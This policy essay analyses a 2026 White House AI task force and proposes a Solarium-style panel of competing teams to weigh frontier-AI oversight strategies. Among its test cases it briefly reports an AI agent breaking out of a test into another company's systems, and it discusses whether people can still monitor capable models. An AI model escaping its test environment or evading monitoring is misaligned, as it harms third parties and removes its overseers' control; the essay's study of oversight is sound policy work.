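| December 3 | Members of the force meet the six companies to set dates |
| December 31 | The companies should have an internal safety team and an outside auditor |
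| January 31, 2027 | The companies should have minimum standards for internal controls and aim to hold their first board reviews |
| February 1 or 12, 2027 | The force's report is due |

The force's report could be due 120 days after October 4, when Trump announced the force, but *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) says the 120 days began when the force's charter was adopted. Under either deadline, the force will have to judge self-policing by companies with almost no record of how it works. The administration's main example is the accord, and the companies' boards may not review compliance with it until the day before the earlier deadline.

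According to Reuters, officials and companies at the December meeting repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

### The officials it has to reconcile

Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, described a divided administration. Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary review of models before release. The Commerce Department manages those reviews and has already used them for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Bessent had been involved since at least April, when he and Vance questioned technology executives about security before the release of Anthropic's Mythos, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*

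Sacks and Michael represent the other camp. They worry that model development will slow and that new regulation would leave the leading companies with fewer competitors.

These two camps differ less than the available strategies do. In early October Bessent called AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist and urged the industry to police itself, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. He and Michael may disagree about whether officials should see a model before release, but neither appears to want a regulator that could block it. If the force only settles their dispute, it will have compared two mild options and left out the stronger ones.

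Until now the administration has moved between the camps' positions without openly choosing one. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) observed that the June order set up government scrutiny of frontier models, but the September accord apparently went in the other direction. In June, the Brennan Center, a legal institute that often criticizes Trump, had already complained of "contradictory impulses." Its *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cited a chaotic federal ban on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

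A force that includes both camps could end this back-and-forth. But if its members negotiate a single report, Trump will see only their compromise, which is the problem Project Solarium was meant to avoid.

### A framework that companies could not read

The White House's handling of voluntary review over the summer gives little reason to expect the force to work in the open. The June order required a framework for the reviews by August 1, and a White House official told Semafor that the work had finished on schedule (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). On August 4 the administration briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on the framework. It had no plans to publish the document, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Companies that were not briefed had to decide whether to volunteer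 for a process they could not read about. Smaller AI companies were unhappy, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation and a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, had criticized the administration in June for subjecting companies to review without a stated standard. Publishing the framework could have answered his criticism. There is a reasonable case for keeping the hacking benchmark secret, since companies could train their models to do well on it. That does not justify hiding the procedure, such as how a company applies, how long officials take and what happens if a model does badly. Without those details, nobody outside the briefed group can compare the voluntary scheme with licensing.

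The administration has also been vague about Demis Hassabis's proposal for a self-regulatory organization. The September accord includes no such body and covers only the companies that chose to sign. Microsoft and Amazon attended the ceremony but declined to sign, although Microsoft's chief executive had endorsed Hassabis's stronger plan.

The idea may still come back. Daws (2026) wrote in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Clayton would know how one works because he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator on which Hassabis modeled his plan. But the White House has not published an assessment of that plan, so outsiders cannot tell why the accord left it out.

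### How the force measures up as a comparison

A government comparing oversight strategies must first decide which ones to include. The force's remit is fairly broad on paper, covering existing statutes and possible steps by Congress, according to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*. Under its charter, the force will also reportedly consider whether companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and hacking. Its report to Trump should cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation.

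But its leaders had narrowed the options before they began. On September 30 Clayton rejected a pause in developing more advanced models and argued that consumer-protection and product-liability laws already cover the harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Kupor also opposed slowing down, arguing that foreign rivals would carry on. Both positions are respectable, but they are among the answers a comparison would test.

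Clayton often points out that the United States promoted aviation and safety at the same time. It did so partly through licensing, an option he has shown little interest in for AI. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified it. Congress later decided that one agency should not handle both promotion and safety, and in 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people, it removed the promotion of air travel from the agency's duties.

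The force's leaders have divided the work by subject instead of setting up separate teams to argue for rival strategies. Clayton took the accord, originally with the national cyber director, and Michael took the reporting system. Kupor started by collecting views from the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries. This is a sensible way to work quickly, but it leaves nobody responsible for making the best case for licensing or for a federal statute with compulsory audits. The science council's report won't solve this problem, because an estimate of how dangerous AI is does not show which strategy would deal with the danger best.

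Lack of time is not a good excuse. Eisenhower's three teams took about six weeks, and the force has 17.

The force also has not published criteria for comparing strategies. Its leaders talk about two goals, staying ahead of other countries and acting responsibly, which will sometimes conflict. Kupor hinted at their relative weight when he told Curi that everyone in the administration agrees that "we need to win". Under that standard, a strategy that delayed American models by a month could be rejected even if it prevented a serious accident.

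The force does best on the question of who decides. Trump asked for the report and will receive it, an advantage that California's working group also had. However, he is not required to publish the report or explain which alternatives he rejected. If he wants a new statute, he will also need Congress to pass it, and Democrats will have controlled Congress for only about a month.

### Coordination and the case against fixed rules

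Trump's announcement describes the force's task as "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government", and its critics think that is all it will do. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the force had no durable strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or just publicity. Trahan is not neutral, because she is trying to pass her own federal statute, but the force's work in its first two months mostly fits the critics' description.

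Coordination is defensible because the FTC, the Justice Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies all deal with the same few companies, and somebody should make sure a company reports an accident once and gets one answer. The government would need this coordination under any oversight strategy. The new reporting system could also supply much-needed evidence for a later comparison of strategies.

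Kupor argues that choosing a detailed legal regime now would be a mistake. He told Curi that the worst thing the government could do would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory scheme on it that had unintended consequences. He thinks rigid legislation could become obsolete immediately, and he suggested that several agencies might end up dividing the work of regulating AI.

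Kupor is right about statutes that fix a computing threshold or name a particular test, which will age badly. But Congress can write the goal into law and let an agency change the tests, and Hassabis's self-regulatory organization is designed to update its benchmarks. Kupor's argument therefore supports flexible rules over rigid ones, but it doesn't show whether the rules should be binding.

It also fits awkwardly with his preference for existing law. According to The News International's *how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI safety*, the force will focus less on assessing what frontier models can do and more on standards based on current criminal and civil law. Legal experts warned that this would be difficult because product-liability and anti-hacking laws were not written with AI models in mind. If old knowledge is the problem, relying on even older laws does not solve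 it. Courts can adapt them case by case, but usually only after someone has been harmed.

Kupor does not want to rely entirely on the companies' word. In an October interview described in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to check compliance and enforce the law. He and other officials also think audits and reports to boards carry serious consequences under securities law. A director who hid an alarming audit might well face a lawsuit. But securities law mainly protects investors from being misled, so it gives much less protection to a hospital hacked by a badly controlled model.

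### The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress had already created a longer-lasting body that looks further ahead. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 told the Defense Department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must forecast how AI will develop, including whether and how it might reach artificial general intelligence, study what rival countries are doing, and propose how the department should evaluate, adopt and govern systems more advanced than today's. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027, and the committee expires at the end of that year.

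(It is separate from the department's Super Intelligence Office. That is the new name, since November 13, of the office that runs many of the Pentagon's AI programs, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).)

Unlike the force, the steering committee has a task defined by law, a report that Congress is entitled to see, and more than a year and a half to revise its forecasts. But its job is to decide how the military should use and control advanced AI, not how the government should supervise the companies that build it. Its leaders are defense officials, who have good reason to want powerful models soon, and the law does not require them to hear a case for licensing or a slowdown. The committee would be more useful for giving people who are arguing about oversight a shared set of forecasts, much as Eisenhower's three teams all heard the same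 intelligence briefings. However, both reports are due at almost the same time, so the force may finish its recommendations before it can read the committee's forecasts.

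## Designing a competitive panel for frontier AI

The Super Intelligence Force must report to the president by a deadline, but it has no competing teams. The design below shows how a president could add them. Much of it comes from *The National Strategy Playbook* (Smith, Agha and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a method for choosing Britain's long-term strategies that includes a modern version of Project Solarium. The Playbook is not government policy, and several of the institutions it relies on do not exist yet.

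In their paper on the 1953 exercise, Smith and colleagues asked eight questions about using the method today:

- Does it work outside national security?
- Who would give it authority?
- How open should it be?
- How would the teams get data and expertise?
- Can several contests run at once?
- How would the result reach the people who have to act on it?
- Can small teams include enough different kinds of people?
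- Which topics should a government try first?

The Heywood Fellowship team planned to answer some of these questions by piloting the method on one or two policy problems. In October 2026 the fellowship's website listed no results from a pilot. The next fellow's team worked on the global economy and used a different method, writing scenarios "to test strategies against". Lucy Smith, the lead author, became the British civil service's director general for national strategy in January 2026, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's profile *Lucy Smith*. Officials may therefore be trying the method privately, but others can't learn from that yet.

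The US government should run a small trial first. Two small teams could spend two weeks arguing over whether incident reports should be compulsory. The organizers would learn, at little expense, whether companies answer questions and whether the teams' arguments are useful. The full exercise might then run for twelve weeks.

| Weeks | Step |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Five drafters write the terms of reference and criteria, and send questions to the companies |
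| 3–8 | Four teams build their cases, working separately for the first four weeks |
| 9 | The teams question each other, and neutral assessors report on disputed facts |
| 10 | The teams present to the president on a single day |
| 11–12 | The president issues a written decision with reasons |

### Four strategies and a list of exclusions

| Team | Assigned strategy | A question it would struggle to answer |
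|---|---|---|
| A | Existing law and voluntary review | What happens if a company refuses to share a dangerous model? |
| B | An industry-funded self-regulatory organization | What stops the companies from controlling a body they pay for? |
| C | Licensing by a public regulator | Which test is reliable enough to justify refusing a license? |
| D | Limits agreed with other countries | What should the United States do until China signs? |

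Team A would defend roughly the government's current policy, so that the option of doing nothing new has an advocate. Team D could start from Plan A, a road map to 2040 by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a joint regulatory regime with China as the plan's central element.

The options exclude a federal statute with compulsory audits because it falls between B and C, and the Playbook recommends sharply contrasting strategies rather than points on a scale. This is a real drawback, since Congress may eventually pass a statute of that kind. The president could still ask for a compromise after hearing the teams, but a separate staff should write it, since the teams refused to do so in 1953.

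The design also leaves out a government takeover of AI development because the panel's subject is how to supervise private companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) analyzes such a takeover in detail. Anyone who thinks private AI companies cannot be supervised will object, with some reason, so the drafters should publish and explain every exclusion.

Whoever writes the list of options can easily bias the comparison. OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly described three possible endgames to his staff: an international inspection body, a single research consortium, and one company that shuts out all its rivals. He called the third "terrible", according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. If nobody would choose that option, the real choice is between the other two.

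### Writing the questions and criteria

The five drafters would not join a team, work for an AI company or own shares in one. They would give each team its strategy but no assumptions about disputed facts, such as how close Chinese AI is to the American frontier. Teams cannot test assumptions built into their instructions, as some were in 1953.

An existing proposal shows how much a panel's instructions matter. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president, calls for a six-month steering committee of well-known scientists and technologists. The committee would report directly to the president, which is a good arrangement. But because the memo begins with the goal of beating China to AGI, the committee would decide how to race without considering whether racing is wise.

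The drafters might propose six criteria for the oversight panel: the power to stop a dangerous release, how soon the strategy would take effect, its cost, its effect on competition with China, its resistance to capture by industry, and how easily a later government could reverse it. The president would publish the weight he gives each criterion before seeing any team's case, so people would notice if he later ignored those weights.

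The Playbook has Britain's Treasury keep a balanced scorecard. The American treasury secretary has already taken a side in the debate over AI oversight, so the president's budget office could estimate the costs instead, and the Government Accountability Office could check them. Each team would score all four strategies, not just its own.

The teams would also have to explain how their strategy would handle the same three cases:

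- An AI agent breaks out of a test and into another company's systems, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026.
- A company finds a dangerous ability in a model that it uses only internally.
- A foreign developer publishes the weights of a powerful model.

The third case is especially awkward for Team C, because an American regulator could not refuse a license to a developer that never applies for one.

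### Evidence that companies hold

The teams would know much less about frontier models than the companies do. Mahmood argued in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (May 2026) that companies no longer gave the public access to their best models because the latest systems were so good at hacking. Without access, independent researchers can hardly check claims about these models.

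The drafters would therefore send every frontier company the same questions in the first week. They would ask what dangerous abilities the company had found and when, which models it uses only internally, and how much of its AI research those models now do. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi passes on Apollo Research's similar request that the government get reports on how far companies have automated their AI research.

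All four teams would see the same answers, along with the government's own test results and the science council's risk report if it is ready. Without this shared information, Team B would probably know the most, because its supporters run the companies.

The president could not force a company to answer, but he could publish the names of those that refused. Some would refuse for fear of helping the FTC's investigation. The president could order the panel's staff not to pass answers to the FTC, except for incidents that companies already have to report by law. He could not promise to keep the answers from Congress, which might subpoena them. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities in Congress will start their own investigations.

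### Believers on the teams, outsiders as judges

Each team would have about seven members who sincerely support its strategy, since the experiments on dissent found that sincere dissenters helped groups more than people playing a part did. The Playbook also asks for members who "emphatically believe" in their option. It recommends starting recruitment before the leader formally approves the topic, using contracts that cover pay and commercial secrets, and then carrying out background checks and security clearance.

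Financial ties matter less for an advocate than for a judge. An AI executive could join Team B if she disclosed her shares, because everyone expects Team B to favor self-regulation. But she could not draft the criteria or serve as an assessor. Limiting each team to two current company employees would keep any one firm from dominating it.

Team C would be harder to staff. Many people who understand frontier models well have worked for companies that would need a license. A former employee who still owned shares would be arguing against her own financial interest, which could make her more convincing or more lenient toward the companies. The organizers should pay Team C's members properly and give them the same technical staff as the other teams.

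Seven people also cannot represent every state, industry and profession with a stake in AI. Smith and colleagues left this problem unsolved because the method depends on small teams that can move quickly. In this design, all four teams would question the same outside witnesses, including state officials, small developers and people who run hospitals and power companies.

### Cross-examination, including on China

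The Playbook lets the organizers decide how far to isolate the teams. In this design, the teams would exchange drafts after four weeks, then have two weeks to revise. In week 9, each team would question each of the others for 20 minutes. The twelve sessions would take four hours in total, so they could comfortably fit in one day. Three assessors with no stake in the outcome would then write a page on each factual dispute, stating what the evidence supports and what remains unknown.

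A fifth group would play China, the European Union and other governments, and respond to all four strategies, because plans for AI often misjudge how rivals will respond. In March 2025 Eric Schmidt and two AI executives warned that an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence could provoke China into a preemptive strike. They wrote that the plan's supporters wrongly assumed rivals would accept a permanent disadvantage. The three thought the threat of sabotage would stop any country from racing ahead. RAND experts replied that this was optimistic too, because cloud computing leaves few central targets and governments would struggle to tell how far a rival had got. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reported both arguments.

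This group would ask Team D the hardest questions. In Plan A's scenario, other countries behave naturally and even try to thwart the United States, but the United States "makes only good choices". A president can learn a lot from this best case but also needs to know what happens after one bad choice.

### One decision-maker with only some of the power

The president would have to attend all day and decide personally. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, whom Smith and colleagues cite, thought the 1953 exercise did better than the Cyberspace Solarium Commission partly because its only client was a president who knew the subject deeply. No recent president has known AI as well as Eisenhower knew war. The assessors' notes and an evening or two of briefings beforehand would help, but the president's lack of expertise remains a weakness of the design.

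Eisenhower also had more control over the policy he was choosing than a president would have over AI. Each team would therefore have to divide its plan into the actions required of the president, agencies, Congress, states, companies and foreign governments. Teams whose strategies need a new law would attach a draft bill. The party leaders and committee chairs who would handle those bills would observe the presentations, since they would have little reason to adopt a conclusion they had never heard defended.

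The written decision would answer five questions:

- Which strategy did the president choose, and which did he reject?
- Which criterion or disputed fact mattered most?
- What is the best argument against his choice, and why did it fail to persuade him?
- Who has to do what, and by when?
- What event would make him reconsider?

Two weeks is very little time for this, given that Eisenhower's officials needed three and a half months to produce a directive. But the president would only have to settle the direction and the reasons, and officials could work out the details afterwards.

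Most of the exercise could be public. The White House would publish the terms of reference, the members' names and finances, the four cases, the scorecards and the decision. Test results and intelligence would go in a classified annex. If the deciding reason was secret, the president would at least have to say so. The Playbook also proposes a university-based observatory whose staff would get clearance to watch even sensitive teams and would report publicly on the methods. An American version could report to Congress.

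Outside members would probably bring the panel under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. A team of committed believers could not meet the act's balance rule by itself, so the government should set up all four teams as a single committee.

### What changes while the teams work

AI models will improve during the exercise. One measure of this is a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles roughly every four months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires an 80 percent success rate. Fist and colleagues give longer doubling times for AI capabilities, seven months in software development and five in cybersecurity.

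If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months.

| Period | Example | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | The teams' work | 1.3-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 12 weeks | The whole design | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 120 days | The Super Intelligence Force | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 13 months | The proposed Economy of the Future Commission | 9.5-fold | 3.6-fold |

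Suppose the best model can do 16-hour tasks when the work begins. If that length doubles every four months, the best model could do 20-hour tasks after six weeks, 32-hour tasks after 120 days and 152-hour tasks, almost four working weeks, after 13 months.

Nobody can currently check such a forecast well. METR, which developed the measure, warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it had already estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A longer horizon also does not necessarily mean more danger.

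The panel's list of what models can do might be wrong within weeks, while its argument about whether companies should fund whoever judges them would be much the same a year later. The teams should therefore keep test results and thresholds in an appendix that officials can update.

Shortening the setup makes more sense than shortening the exercise, because the horizon would grow 2.8-fold in the six months that a congressional commission can take to get started. Cutting the teams' work from six weeks to two would reduce the horizon's growth during that work only from about 1.27-fold to 1.08-fold, and the teams would lose most of their time to answer each other. The organizers could shorten the setup by, for example, choosing people who already have security clearances. If recruitment added six weeks to this design, the total growth would be about twofold, the same as for the force's 120 days.

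Interim measures protect the public while the panel works. Companies could agree to keep sharing models before release and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Both steps would be useful under all four strategies. They should expire soon after the decision is due, because otherwise a government that found the choice difficult could let them continue instead of deciding.

### Triggers and repeats

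Fist and colleagues suggest that the government first specify the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies passed that point, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

| Possible trigger | Who has the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
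| A model passes a set perplexity score | Companies | Measures general ability, not danger |
| AI does a set share of a company's AI research | Companies | Companies can count the share in different ways |
| A model passes a set time horizon | METR and companies | Unreliable above 16 hours |
| An AI agent breaks into an outside system | Companies and victims | Comes after some harm |

The perplexity trigger is OpenAI's idea. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes requiring developers to show sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI has published its own perplexity progress, although competitors could use the information.

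OpenAI may well be sincere, but it has an interest in the result. It paused some training in September and complained that this put it at a competitive disadvantage, which a shared standard would reduce. Perplexity scores depend on the text and on how a model splits it into tokens, so the government would have to set a common test and run it itself.

Two triggers that rely on different evidence would be safer, such as the share of research that AI does and a serious break-in. A company might hide how much research AI does, but it would find a break-in harder to hide from the victim. If either trigger were met, the president would have 30 days to confirm or change the strategy.

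Scheduled repeats catch changes that no trigger was designed to detect. The Playbook would review national strategy every five years, which is too slow for AI. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon would grow about 33,000-fold in that period, though that is too far to extrapolate the trend. Even in six months it would grow 2.8-fold. A short review every six months seems about right, with the four teams returning for two days to say what has changed. Holding the full exercise twice a year would exhaust the members and leave agencies no time to carry out anything.

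Triggers are probably the most useful of these remedies if the evidence is good, because they respond to actual events. Since much of that evidence belongs to companies, a government should not rely on triggers without the scheduled review.

### Why not just decide?

Opponents of such a panel have a strong case. The government already has a task force, a forthcoming science council report and several written plans. The panel would leave companies under voluntary rules for twelve more weeks, and officials could use it to reject calls for a law. Democrats have already objected that a task force cannot replace enforceable safeguards, according to Hindustan Times, and a competitive panel cannot replace them either.

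The panel could also give an appearance of fairness to a decision the president had already made. Clayton expects AI governance to develop through dialogue and has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. If the White House has privately ruled out licensing, Team C's members can either take part and help the president claim that he listened, or refuse and leave their case to people who believe in it less.

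The objection about delay is easier to answer. Congress is unlikely to create a licensing agency within twelve weeks anyway, and committees could hold hearings while the teams worked. Interim measures would cover part of the risk. The panel could save time later, because Team C would give legislators a draft bill and the other teams' best objections to it. But if officials faced an urgent danger, such as the imminent release of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, they should act without waiting for a panel.

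Publication partly answers the second objection, since a president who rejected licensing would have to give reasons that Congress, reporters and the next president could examine. But publication alone would not make the contest honest, so before the teams start, the president should sign terms of reference in which he states that he is willing to choose any of the four strategies and names the evidence that would persuade him to adopt the one he likes least. If he will not sign, the organizers should cancel the exercise. The Playbook is more flexible and lets the prime minister and officials decide whether an option the government dislikes should stay in the later public debate.

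By that standard, the current administration does not look ready for the full design. Its officials have publicly rejected a pause and shown little interest in licensing. Congressional leaders could instead commission the four cases and hear them in January or later, but that would bring back the problem of getting many decision-makers to agree.
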